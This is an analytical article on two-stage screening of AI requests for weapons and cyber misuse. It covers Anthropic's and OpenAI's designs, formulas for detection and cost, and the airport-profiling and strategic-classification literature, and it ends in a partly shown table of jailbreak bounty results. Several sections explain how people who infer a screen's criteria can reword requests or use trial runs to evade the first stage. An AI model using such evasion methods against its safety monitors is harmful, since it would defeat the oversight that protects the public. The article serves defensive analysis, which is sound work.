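# Tiered screening of AI requests when the screening criteria are public or inferable

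## What is tiered screening, and what can outsiders know about it?

Tiered screening is a way of checking requests to an AI system, and its responses, for signs of serious misuse. A fast automated check runs on everything, and a slower, stronger check runs only on the small part that the first one flags. Doctors screen for rare diseases in much the same way, with an inexpensive test for everybody and a better one for those who test positive. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use tiered screening against a short list of dangers, mainly help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They also train the models to refuse such requests, but that training sometimes fails, and screening is meant to stop the answers that the model would otherwise give.

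The first stage is a check that uses little compute. It either escalates a request to the second stage or clears it, letting it through without further review. A screen's criteria are everything that decides the outcome: the written policy, the features the checks use, the thresholds, and the models that apply them. People who know the criteria, or can work them out, may change what they ask or who asks it. How much protection remains then depends on how the stages divide the work and how much outsiders can find out.

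### Why two stages

The case for two stages is that harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate single check can stop far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Both numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody knows the true count of harmful requests because the ones a screen misses go unrecorded. A single check that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would stop 99 harmful requests a day and about 100,000 harmless ones.

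Deployed screens refuse far less than that. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage screen that Anthropic built for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran on live traffic throughout December 2025. The first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole marked 0.05% for refusal. At those rates, 10 million requests a day produce 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. Only 100 requests in the example are harmful, so at most 2% of the refusals are of harmful requests. At least 4,900 are false positives, meaning harmless requests that the screen blocks or hands to a weaker model. Some of these may be deliberate, since a provider can choose to block harmless requests close to the dangerous ones as a safety margin. If 1,000 requests a day were harmful instead of the assumed 100, the ceiling would be 20%.

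The two stages concentrate the harmful requests. One request in 100,000 is harmful across all traffic, compared with at best one in 5,500 among escalated requests and one in 50 among refused ones. The first stage alone could not achieve this. If it refused everything it flagged, it would turn away 550,000 requests a day. If the provider raised the threshold until it flagged only 5,000, a weak classifier would let many more of the harmful requests through. The strong check alone would work, but running it on all traffic takes about 18 times as much compute as running it on 5.5%. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, an escalated request has not yet been refused, so the first stage can be wrong often, and a cheaper, weaker model is good enough.

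Human reviewers could not handle the second stage at this scale either. At one minute per exchange, reviewing 550,000 escalations would take about 9,200 hours, or a full working day for about 1,150 people. Reviewing the 5,000 refusals would take 83 hours, or a full day for roughly ten people. In the systems Anthropic and OpenAI have described, the second stage is a model, and human reviewers come after it.

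### Detection and cost

Two shares describe how well a tiered screen detects harm. Escalation recall, *q*, is the share of harmful requests that the first stage escalates. Review recall, *r*, is the share of escalated harmful requests that the second stage catches. Overall detection, *D*, is their product:

*D* = *q* × *r*

If the first stage escalates 90 of the 100 harmful requests and the second stage catches 80% of those, the screen stops 72 of them, and *D* is 0.72. Of the 28 that get through, 10 never reached the second stage and 18 passed it. The formula does not assume that the two stages make their mistakes independently, because *r* is measured only on requests that the first stage escalated. Using the second stage's recall on all harmful requests instead will understate *D* if both stages tend to miss the same requests.

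The second-stage model never reads what the first stage clears, so *D* can never exceed *q*. A perfect second stage would raise detection in the example only from 72 to 90. If *r* stays the same, a fall in *q* lowers overall detection in the same proportion, however good the second-stage model is. This is why it matters so much what people know about the first stage.

The running cost per request has an equally simple form. Let *c*₁ be the cost of the first stage on one request, *c*₂ the cost of the second stage, and *e* the escalated share, meaning the share of all traffic that the first stage sends on:

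*C* = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

Before the probe-based screen for Sonnet 4.5, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a cascade of two ordinary classifiers to guard an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second. With *c*₂ set to 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 0.33 / 0.43, or about 77%, which matches the share they report. The first stage used most of the compute because it ran on all traffic. Making the second stage more efficient would therefore have saved little, and the obvious improvement was a first stage that uses almost no compute.

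In the later system, *c*₁ is close to zero and *e* is 5.5%, so the formula gives a cost of 0.055. This is 7.9 times lower than 0.43, and Cunningham and colleagues report a reduction of roughly eight times. However, they attribute a threefold reduction, out of 5.4 in total, to the newer second-stage model alone. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, while the formula predicts 2.3. Rounding may explain part of the difference.

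| Anthropic's screens | Escalated share | Compute (older system = 100) | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: one classifier for requests, one for answers | no escalation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One strong classifier for the whole exchange | no escalation | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | about 10% | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | about 5.5% | 3.5 | 0.050% |

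As the last column shows, the cascade refuses almost exactly as much traffic as the single strong classifier, and the probe-based system refuses slightly more. Compared with running one strong check on everything, using two stages saved Anthropic computation but hardly reduced wrongful refusals.

### Anthropic's design: a probe and a classifier

Anthropic calls its screens Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules, a "constitution". The constitution for these systems covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage of the production system is a linear probe, a classifier that uses very little compute and reads the internal activations of the model it protects. Activations are the numbers that a language model computes at each layer for every token (a word or a piece of one). The probe multiplies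 these numbers by fixed weights, adds them up, and converts the sum into an estimate of how likely the exchange is to be harmful.

The probe adds almost no work because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

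The probe is simple enough that one odd token could push its score over the threshold. To prevent this, the researchers average the score over 16 consecutive tokens in training and keep a running average when the probe is in use. In training, they also give the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, because the labels apply to whole exchanges and a harmful exchange often opens harmlessly. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one shared the same opening, ordinary training would push the probe's score for that opening towards one half, even though the opening is harmless.

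In operation the probe scores the exchange continuously while the model writes its answer. As long as the score stays below a threshold, the exchange goes through. Once the score crosses the threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, a classifier that Anthropic made by further training of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. This classifier reads the text of the request and answer together, and the system then combines both scores (on a log-odds scale) and refuses if the result is too high:

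final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the scores helped because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On recorded attack attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with those of the strong text classifier than the scores of two text classifiers agreed with each other. The probe determines which exchanges go to the classifier and also supplies more than half of the final score. An exchange that only just crosses the threshold has a low probe score, so the classifier's score must be higher for the system to refuse. In this design *q* and *r* are therefore linked, and a change in the traffic that lowered the probe's scores would tend to lower both.

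### OpenAI's design: a topic filter and a reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report for a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use a computer, describes a different division of work between two stages. The first stage determines only whether content is about biology, without separating harmful from harmless content. Everything on the topic goes to the second stage, a reasoning model that places the answer in a taxonomy of biological threats, which determines whether the user may see it. The system covered all of the agent's traffic and checked user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

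OpenAI set the topic filter's threshold to find at least 95% of biology-related content. In tests on a sample resembling production traffic, the filter found 96.0%, and 73.7% of what it flagged was biology-related (its precision). For every 100 biology-related messages, it escalated 96, along with about 34 on other subjects. On a test set of deliberately hard cases, the reasoning monitor found 83.8% of the content it should have stopped, with a precision of 64.7%.

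The 96.0% is recall for biology as a topic, and harmful requests may be easier or harder to recognise as biology than ordinary ones. The 83.8% comes from a different test set, which consisted of borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Neither number is *q* or *r* for real harmful traffic, so multiplying them (0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80) does not give the system's overall detection rate.

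A topic filter also limits how much the operator can save, because it must escalate nearly all on-topic traffic to keep recall high. A first stage that looks for signs of harm, as Anthropic's does, can clear most ordinary biology questions. However, identifying a request's topic is easier than detecting signs of harm.

In February 2026 OpenAI applied the same two stages to cybersecurity when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It set the topic filter to find at least 90% of cybersecurity content. On hard test cases, the reasoning monitor caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have flagged, with a precision of 37.1%, and 88.8% of the model's responses it should have flagged, with a precision of 24.1%. About three in four of the responses it flagged in that test were false positives. OpenAI says it chose to favour recall, and concedes that false positives add to the volume of review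 and can delay the discovery of truly malicious users.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes one system for both domains. The first stage now consists of several topic classifiers, some of which work on the model's activations. If any of them flags content, it goes to the second stage, a "safety reasoner" similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open-weight model for applying written safety policies. For higher-risk uses, classifiers also monitor the activations during the answer. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it, and the answer then either resumes or stops for good. OpenAI revises these arrangements often, and its *Deployment safety* index already lists further cards, including one for GPT-6 Cyber and an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra.

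### What follows a flag

When the second stage flags a request, the system may block the answer, either before it starts or partway through. A milder response is to have a weaker model answer instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for users of Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, explains that some cybersecurity requests, such as those for exploits, go to the older Opus 4.8. Certain dual-use biology requests to Opus 5.5 (those with both legitimate and dangerous applications) go to Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked rather than rerouted. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page for developers describes a similar arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, in which suspicious requests went to the earlier GPT-5.2.

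Other consequences affect the account and may come later. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a blocked response also triggers automated review, with human review when needed. The company may suspend the account and, in egregious cases, notify the police. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI kept a running risk tally for each account, with strikes and expert review, and asked people who often used high-risk cyber functions to verify their identity. By the time of Astra, OpenAI could also monitor an account more closely or apply stricter blocking to it without banning it. Both companies run programs that let vetted researchers and security professionals obtain looser limits.

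These consequences matter beyond deterrence because they differ in what they reveal to users. A user who is blocked or switched to another model learns at once that something in the exchange triggered the screening. Under human review, the user may learn nothing until the account loses access, and even then may not know which request caused it.

### Four levels of outside knowledge

"Knowing the criteria" can mean at least four things. A person may know the written policy on which kinds of request the provider means to stop. They may know the architecture, meaning which checks run, in what order and on what material. They may know the exact thresholds or weights, which would let them calculate the screen's verdict on a given request. Or they may know the outcomes of requests they have sent. These levels are not strictly cumulative, since someone can see outcomes without having read the policy.

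| Level | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Categories public, with examples | Threat taxonomies public in summary; full policy text internal |
| Architecture | Public in detail | Public in outline |
| Thresholds and weights | Formula for combining scores public; cut-offs and model weights private | Recall targets for some first stages public; cut-offs and weights private |
| Outcome of each request | Visible to the sender | Visible to the sender |

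The public summaries of screening policy are fairly informative. OpenAI's February 2026 cyber taxonomy separates low-risk dual-use work, high-risk dual-use work such as large-scale scanning, and harmful actions such as stealing credentials. It shows roughly where OpenAI draws the line, but not how the monitor treats cases close to it. A few outsiders have seen fuller policy text. For the ChatGPT agent tests, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, both its policy text and its monitor's reasoning. OpenAI said this access made weaknesses easier to find than they would be for malicious users.

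Providers are most guarded about the third row. Cunningham and colleagues publish the 0.55 and 0.45 in the final formula, but their account of the production system omits the scores at which the probe escalates and the system refuses. Someone who knows a filter's recall target, such as finding at least 95% of biology content, still does not know which messages it misses. OpenAI keeps a longer internal safeguards report and says it withholds details that could be useful to attackers. People who work on these systems disagree about whether such secrecy does any good.

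The sender sees the final result but little of how the screen reached it. Anthropic shows a notice when a conversation switches models and labels the answer with the model that wrote it, and developers who use its API receive a stop reason. In the Astra tests, OpenAI gave outside testing firms feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the system, and noted that ordinary product access gives less insight.

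### Published and inferable

The table covers what providers have chosen to publish or display. This differs from what outsiders can infer, which includes some unpublished details and leaves out some published ones.

How much a company publishes about a screening system does not determine how well outsiders can predict its decisions. OpenAI has published much less about its topic filter than Anthropic has about its probe. Yet anybody can predict fairly well what the filter will do, because it checks whether a message is about biology, and a person can judge that by reading the message. Anthropic has published its probe's layers, its training method and the formula that uses its score, but the probe's verdict on a particular exchange depends on weights and activations that stay inside the company. A reader who used the same method on another model would get a different probe.

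Thresholds are the clearest example of an unpublished detail that outsiders may partly infer. Each trial request, sent to learn what gets flagged, shows which side of the line that request falls on, but this reflects the final decision and reveals less about the first stage. At the rates that Cunningham and colleagues report, about 545,000 of the 550,000 daily escalations in the example would end without a refusal, and Anthropic's help page mentions no notice for these cases. A refusal by the screen shows that the first stage escalated the exchange, but an ordinary answer can follow whether or not it did. A refusal may also come from the model's own training, which makes the screen's behaviour harder to infer from outside.

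Inferences also go out of date, and they may not carry over from one user to another. OpenAI warns that its enforcement thresholds differ between products and will continue to change. It also makes the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it rates as higher-risk. Anthropic says it is working to factor account trust signals into its safeguards as it refines them. Where criteria depend on the account, two people can send the same words on the same day and get different results, so neither can be sure that the limits they inferred apply to the other.

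## How much detection is lost once people adapt to the first stage?

Someone who has worked out roughly what the first stage looks for can change a request until it passes. This lowers escalation recall, *q*, and therefore overall detection, *q* × *r*.

If a first stage escalates 95% of harmful requests and a second stage catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives, together they catch 85.5%. If people adapt until the first stage escalates only 30% of harmful requests, detection falls to 27%. Even a perfect second stage would then raise it only to 30%.

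| Escalation recall (*q*) | Detection if the second stage catches 90% | Detection with a perfect second stage | Compared with escalating a random 5.5% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85.5% | 95% | 17 times as good |
| 60% | 54% | 60% | 11 times as good |
| 30% | 27% | 30% | 5.5 times as good |
| 5.5% | 5% | 5.5% | the same |
| 1% | 0.9% | 1% | less than a fifth as good |

The provider's costs stay about the same when detection falls, because nearly everything the first stage escalates is harmless. It still escalates about 5.5% of traffic even when it misses the harmful requests.

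The table assumes that everybody adapts and that *r* stays at 90%, and either assumption may be wrong. If only half of the harmful requests come from people who adapt, *q* averages 62.5% and detection is about 56%. That average is less reassuring than it looks, because the people who adapt are probably also more capable. *r* may also fall with *q*, because Anthropic's design links the two, and in any system a request that somebody has altered to look harmless to the first stage may also look more harmless to the second. If *r* fell to 70% while *q* fell to 30%, detection would be 21%.

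### The break-even with chance

The last column of the table compares the first stage with a very crude alternative. Suppose the provider switched it off and sent a random share *e* of all traffic to the second stage. Random selection treats harmful and harmless requests alike, so it would escalate a share *e* of the harmful ones, and the second stage would catch *e* × *r*. Flagging catches *q* × *r*. The second stage's recall cancels out, and flagging beats chance as long as

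*q* > *e*

With *e* at 5.5%, adaptation has to destroy about 94% of the original recall before random selection would work better than the screen. At a *q* of 30%, the screen has lost two thirds of its detection but is still 5.5 times as good as random selection of the same volume. A screen can therefore become much worse than it was and still be far better than chance, though arguments about screening sometimes conflate the two comparisons.

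The break-even is exact only if the second stage catches the same share of harmful requests whether they were escalated at random or flagged by the first stage. If it caught 90% of the randomly escalated ones but only 60% of the adapted ones that were still flagged, flagging would need a *q* above 8.25% to catch more than random escalation. Anthropic's scoring formula lowers the break-even, because a harmful exchange with a low probe score is less likely to be refused even when it is randomly escalated to the classifier.

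Pushing *q* below *e* also takes more than making harmful requests look ordinary. If they looked exactly like ordinary traffic to the first stage, it would escalate 5.5% of them, the same share as of everything else, and *q* would equal *e*. To go lower, harmful requests have to look safer than the average harmless one, so people need a way to find out which requests the first stage is least likely to flag.

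### Airline passengers and repeated trials

The best-known argument that this can happen concerns airports. In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration deployed the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system, or CAPS. The software compared ticket-purchase data with a secret profile and picked out the 3 to 8% of passengers on each flight who matched it best. Those passengers were searched more closely, and the rest went through a metal detector and answered a few questions about their luggage.

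*Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) argued that keeping the profile secret protected very little, because passengers can tell whether they have been selected for a closer search. A group planning an attack could send its members on harmless trips, see which of them were not selected, and use one of those members for the attack.

They compared two systems that search the same number of people closely. The first picks 8% of passengers at random. The second, modelled on CAPS, picks 6% by profile and 2% at random. They assumed that the closer search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and the ordinary check 25% of the time, and they say openly that these values are arbitrary. The random system then catches

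0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 29%

of attackers. For the profiling system the answer depends on *q*, here the chance that the profile flags the attacker, and their formula simplifies to

0.26 + 0.5 × *q*

If the profile flagged half of all attackers and they did not adapt, the profiling system would catch 51% of attackers. It performs the same as random selection when *q* is 6%, the break-even derived above, because the profile selects 6% of passengers. If *q* falls to zero, the profiling system catches 26%, three points less than random selection (the paper reports four, but its own figures give three).

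Repeated trials can bring *q* that low because they change who the attacker is. If the profile always flags 70% of a group's members and almost never flags the other 30%, its average recall is about 70%, well above the break-even. But a group that has learned which members are flagged will send only someone from the 30%. Recall against that person is close to zero, even though the profile's average recall across the group is unchanged.

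A group cannot be sure after one trip that a member will avoid being flagged, because the profile compares each passenger with the others on the same flight. Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated how many trips it takes, running 7,000 attacks for each setting. They drew risk scores for attackers and ordinary passengers from bell-shaped distributions and put 75 other passengers on every trial flight. The group sent only members who had passed a given number of trials without being flagged. After four such trials the profiling system did worse than random selection, and after six the profile contributed nothing. These results hardly changed with a better profile, which raised the attackers' average score from 50 to 70 and lowered the other passengers' average from 30 to 20.

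A better profile makes adaptation harder in a way that the headline result does not show, because the simulation counts only the successful candidate's trials and leaves out the candidates who failed. If the profile flags the top 6% of scores, the distributions imply that about 70% of the attackers would pass a first trial under the weaker profile and only about 17% under the stronger one. Under the stronger profile, a group would need to try roughly six candidates to find one who passes. The authors call the result's insensitivity to profile quality striking, but it is less so once the failed candidates are counted.

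The argument also depends on several assumptions about the attackers and the airport. The group must be large and varied enough to include someone the profile misses, and it must have the money and patience for trials. A member who gets the closer search on a harmless trip must lose nothing by it, which the authors assume because there is no weapon to find. Finally, the profile must stay the same between the trial and the attack. The authors thought this likely because the Department of Justice reviewed the profile only periodically.

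An AI provider has some influence over the last two, because it can act against accounts that send suspicious trial requests and retrain its first stage. Its users also see less of the screening than airline passengers do, since they may get an ordinary answer whether or not the first stage escalated their request. But rewording a request is far easier than recruiting another person and buying a plane ticket.

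### How much rests on the check that everyone receives

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, examined the dispute over profiling with a more general model. They thought supporters focused on how well the profile would identify terrorists and rarely asked whether the closer search would find anything, while critics overlooked the possibility that a bad result in a trial run might make an attacker give up.

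Their model has a term that the formula *D* = *q* × *r* lacks. Let *b* be the share of attackers that the basic check catches, the one every passenger goes through. Let *r* be the share caught among those selected for the closer search, which includes the basic check. If random selection is rare enough to ignore, their result comes down to

*D* = (1 − *q*) × *b* + *q* × *r*

People the profile misses face the basic check, and people it flags face the closer search. When *b* is zero, the formula reduces to *q* × *r*.

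As an illustration, Martonosi and Barnett set *q* at 50%, *b* at 20% and *r* at 50%, which gives a detection rate of 35%. Raising that to 40% would take a five-point improvement in the basic check, a ten-point improvement in the extra steps of the closer search, or an improvement of nearly 17 points in the profile. They conclude that a given improvement probably helps most in the basic check, which everyone receives.

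That conclusion depends on their stated assumption that a better basic check also improves the closer search, which includes it. Without this spillover, the basic check in their example would also need a ten-point improvement, the same as the closer search. Adaptation then determines which improvement helps more, because the system depends more on the basic check when people are better at avoiding the closer search. At a *q* of 95%, a ten-point gain in *b* adds only half a point to detection, while the same gain in *r* adds 9.5 points. At a *q* of 30%, the gain in *b* adds seven points and the gain in *r* adds three.

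Chakrabarti and Strauss make a similar recommendation. In their random system, raising the share of attackers caught by the basic check from 25% to 40% raises overall detection from 29% to 42.8%, a gain of almost 14 points. Replacing a fully defeated profile with random selection adds only three points.

For an AI provider, the closest equivalent to the basic check is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which applies whether or not the first stage escalates anything. Suppose it stops half of the harmful requests, and that 90% of escalated harmful requests end without a harmful answer, whether the model or the second stage is responsible. Detection then falls from 88% before adaptation to 62% afterwards, when *q* has fallen to 30%. Without the model's refusals, it falls from 85.5% to 27%. This comparison probably overstates how much the refusals help, because the airport model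 treats *b* as fixed, and people who adapt to the screen can also adapt to the model.

### Whether trials can backfire

The second part of the reply concerns attackers who learn something discouraging. Martonosi and Barnett consider a lone attacker who will only go ahead with at least a 25% chance of success. The basic check catches him 20% of the time and the closer search 85% of the time, and the profile has a 60% chance of flagging him. If he makes no trial, his chance of success is

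0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 41%

and he attacks. If he makes a trial first, there is a 60% chance that the profile flags him. He then knows that he has only a 15% chance and gives up. Otherwise he goes ahead with an 80% chance, so overall he succeeds 32% of the time. The trial has made a successful attack less likely.

This is a fair objection to the claim that trials always help the attacker, but the example depends on his refusing a 15% chance of success. If he accepted that chance, he would attack whatever the trial showed, and his overall chance would be 41% again. The number of attackers matters even more. If the profile scores five people independently, there is a 92% chance that it leaves at least one unflagged (1 − 0.6⁵), and sending that person brings the group's overall chance of success to 74%. If the profile recognises that the five are connected and treats them alike, the chance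 of success goes back to 32%.

The disagreement therefore depends mainly on whether the screen can tell that attackers' attempts are connected and whether the prospect of failure deters them. Martonosi and Barnett doubt that terrorist groups are arbitrarily large or that the authorities never notice connections between members. They also expect deterrence to matter a good deal. In their numerical example, improving detection from 35% to 40% lowers the probability of a successful attack from 52% to 42%, and half of that reduction comes from attackers who no longer try. They assume that the lowest chance of success that attackers will accept is spread evenly between 25% and 75%, but admit that nobody knows the real values.

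Deterrence of this kind is likely to be weaker for AI requests, because a failed airport attack usually ends in arrest, whereas the sender of a blocked request often loses only a few minutes unless the provider imposes consequences. Repeated attempts can be easier to link than at airports, at least when they come from the same account.

There is little airport evidence on *q*. Martonosi and Barnett cite a 2003 estimate that the profile would select between 90 and 96% of terrorists, but on 11 September 2001 it flagged only six of the 19 hijackers, or 32%. Airport staff selected three others because of problems with their travel documents. All 19 still boarded, because the closer search did not cover the box cutters they carried. *r* was therefore zero for that plot, and flagging all 19 would not have stopped it.

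Later work in operations research models authorities that also plan ahead. *An Analysis of the Impact of Passenger Profiling for Transportation Security* (2010) compares having no profile with the original arrangement, in which staff searched everyone the profile flagged and sent the rest through a screening device. It found that this arrangement was better on cost, detection, reliability and inconvenience only if the profile was good enough relative to the device. With a very good device, profiling could make all four worse. Tuning separate devices for flagged and unflagged passengers removed much of the problem.

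*Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security* adds attackers who game the profile, and finds that an optimally configured system still does at least as well as one without profiling. This is partly true by construction, because authorities who find the profile worthless can ignore it by tuning both devices identically. But it shows that the 2002 result, in which CAPS did worse than chance, depends on CAPS continuing to give 6% of passengers a closer search based on a profile that no longer worked. An operator who expects adaptation can move that effort elsewhere, for instance into random review.

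### What it costs to change a request

A person writing to an AI system can change the request itself, whereas a group in the airport models can only choose among its existing members. The central quantity is therefore how difficult that change is. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model, a game between two players.

The first player, called Jury, publishes a rule *f* that gives every possible input a value of +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The second player, Contestant, starts with an input *x* and may replace it with another input *y*, at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*) that both players know. Contestant picks the *y* that maximises

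*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

and this choice is called the best response. Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so Contestant changes the input only if the cheapest acceptable version costs less than 2. Jury wants the rule's verdict on the changed input to match the truth about the original one.

The paper opens with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school used it to select pupils, parents could buy an attic full of books and never read them. Once parents knew that the number of books counted, it would quickly stop being informative, because books are cheap.

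An invented example shows how this affects *q*. Suppose the first stage gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and escalates those scoring 50 or more. The sender gains 2 if a request is cleared and loses 0.05 for each point they take off its score, so lowering the score is worthwhile only if it takes less than 40 points. The table gives the starting scores of five harmful requests and the sender's loss from lowering them to each threshold. Getting below a threshold adds slightly to that loss.

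| Original score | Price of getting below 50 | Price of getting below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 65 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| 75 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 85 | 1.75 | 3.75 |
| 95 | 2.25 | 4.25 |

Before anybody adapts, the first stage escalates all five. Once people know the rule, four of them find it worth the effort to get below 50, and *q* drops from 100% to 20%. If lowering the score took twice as much effort, only the first two would do it, and *q* would be 60%. The same rule, equally well known, can therefore lose most of its recall or less than half of it, depending on how much effort it takes to score below 50.

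Jury can also respond by lowering the threshold. If the first stage escalates every request that scores 10 or more, none of the five senders finds it worth adapting, and *q* returns to 100%. In the model, this doesn't affect accuracy on harmless requests either, because somebody whose harmless request scores 45 would bring it below 10 at a cost of about 1.75, just as an able pupil might buy books to be safe.

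Ordinary chatbot users will not adapt this way, since most do not know there is a threshold. With the threshold at 10, the first stage would therefore also escalate all the harmless requests that score between 10 and 50. This is easier to tolerate in a tiered system than with a single check, because an escalated request has not yet been refused. The extra escalations mostly mean more computing for the provider, along with some additional false positives.

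In the model, the cost of changing a request is relative to what the sender stands to gain. Someone with twice as much at stake will accept twice the cost, so a screen that stops idle misuse may not stop a determined person. But some changes also defeat the purpose of the request. Hardt and colleagues, who tested their method on spam from the Brazilian social network Apontador, give the example of a message with a link to malware. The sender could remove the link, but then the message would no longer serve its purpose. The same is true of a harmful request to an AI system when the first stage checks for something the sender cannot change without losing the answer they want.

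In the spam experiments, Hardt and colleagues' method classified more accurately than a standard classifier, even when people gamed the rule only a little and when the assumed costs were partly wrong. That is encouraging, because no operator will know the costs precisely. They can efficiently compute a nearly optimal rule for what they call separable costs, where each starting point and each end point has a value and the cost is the difference between them, as with the price of books. For arbitrary costs, however, they prove that even getting close to the optimum is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still uses their definition and repeats the point about intractability.

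The model also assumes that everyone knows the rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) drops this assumption but notes that people who cannot see the rule will still try to get a favourable result.

### Several tests in a row

*Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) extends the model from one test to several, such as the rounds of a job application. It compares taking the tests one after another with having to satisfy all of them at once. Passing them in sequence never takes more effort and often takes less, because a candidate who has passed the first test no longer has to satisfy it and can prepare only for the next.

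Their example has two features, both starting at zero, and the effort of a change is the straight-line distance moved. The first test requires 4*x*₂ − 3*x*₁ ≥ 1 and the second requires *x*₁ ≥ 1. The nearest point that passes both tests at once is (1, 1), at a distance of √2, or about 1.41. If the tests come one after the other, the candidate can move 0.25 to (0, ¼), pass the first test, and then move 1 to (1, ¼) to pass the second. The total distance is 1.25, although the final point would fail the first test.

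A saving of 12% is modest, but when the two tests require changes in nearly opposite directions, passing both at once can take any multiple of the effort needed to pass them one after the other. The saving disappears if the tests require compatible changes. For candidates who initially fail every test, it is enough that increasing a feature never turns a pass into a fail.

Cohen and colleagues also give a defence. If the firm knows how much change each candidate can make in total, it can raise every threshold by that amount. No unqualified candidate then gets through, and no other set of linear tests with that guarantee accepts more qualified ones.

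How much of this applies to tiered screening depends on whether the content being screened can change between checks. It can when a provider checks different parts of a longer interaction. For example, OpenAI's agent monitor checks user messages, tool calls and final answers, and content that passes one check may differ from what comes later. If each check covered only the latest part, passing them one at a time could be easier than passing them all at once. A later check that covers the whole exchange removes this advantage.

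The result does not carry over when both stages read the same request, because the sender cannot alter it between stages and so gains nothing from the order of the tests. A more basic difference is that Cohen and colleagues' candidates must pass every test, while a request to a tiered screen needs to pass only one. A request that the first stage clears is not checked again, and one that it escalates can still pass the second.

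In the paper's example, passing the first test alone takes 0.2 units of effort and passing the second alone takes 1. Passing both takes 1.25 in sequence and 1.41 together. A sender facing a tiered screen needs to pass only the easier stage, which here takes 0.2. The easier stage will often be the first, since providers choose it because it is cheap to run.

A more recent multi-stage model changes this picture very little. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) studies people who move up or down through levels of increasing difficulty and reward, with all the rules public. At each level, a person can either game the test or make a real improvement, which takes more effort. The classifier may also decline to decide when its confidence is low, but the person then stays at the same level instead of going on to a stronger check.

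Huang and colleagues show that if the levels rise in small enough steps, people who always improve can do better in the long run than people who always game. Their proofs cover people who think only one step ahead, and the condition fails if gaming takes much less effort than improving or if the reward is very large. More fundamentally, a harmful request cannot be honestly improved, since making it acceptable means asking for something else. The model is a better fit for a provider that loosens limits in steps for researchers who can show their work is legitimate.

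## How have AI developers' two-stage screens fared against skilled testers?

Developers recruit testers, known as red-teamers, to find out how hard it is to change a request until it passes an AI screen. The testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of asking that get a model to give answers its safeguards should have stopped. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a single way of asking that works on most harmful questions in a domain.

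### Anthropic's bounty programme

Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions of Anthropic's screen by offering outsiders money to break them. Each tester got access to the protected model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tried to find one approach that drew detailed answers to all of them. The reward rose with the number of questions answered, and the maximum was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the round.

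A language model graded the answers. For each question, it made a checklist from the answers of a model without safeguards, and an answer a tester obtained counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as the unprotected model's. An approach that produced harmful answers to six or more of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. This comparison with an unprotected model is sensible because getting round a screen often makes a model's answers worse.

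The standard is demanding, so the results leave out partial successes. An approach that got complete answers to five of the questions would not count as a high-risk vulnerability, and neither would one that reliably got a dangerous answer to a single question. The paper's main claim, that nobody found a universal jailbreak of the production system, means only that no approach answered all eight questions. A footnote in the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions, and by that definition the testers found one.

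The testers knew the questions and could see what their own attempts produced. In the last two rounds they also had practice questions with the matching checklists. Cunningham and colleagues do not say whether the testers knew how the screen was built, and give no indication that anyone had its thresholds or weights.

### Twenty-one vulnerabilities in four systems

| Anthropic's screens | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Hours to discovery | Refusals on production traffic |
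|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: one classifier for requests, one for answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 27 (mean of the four that answered all eight questions) | 0.073% |
| One strong classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 100 (the one that answered all eight) | 0.038% |
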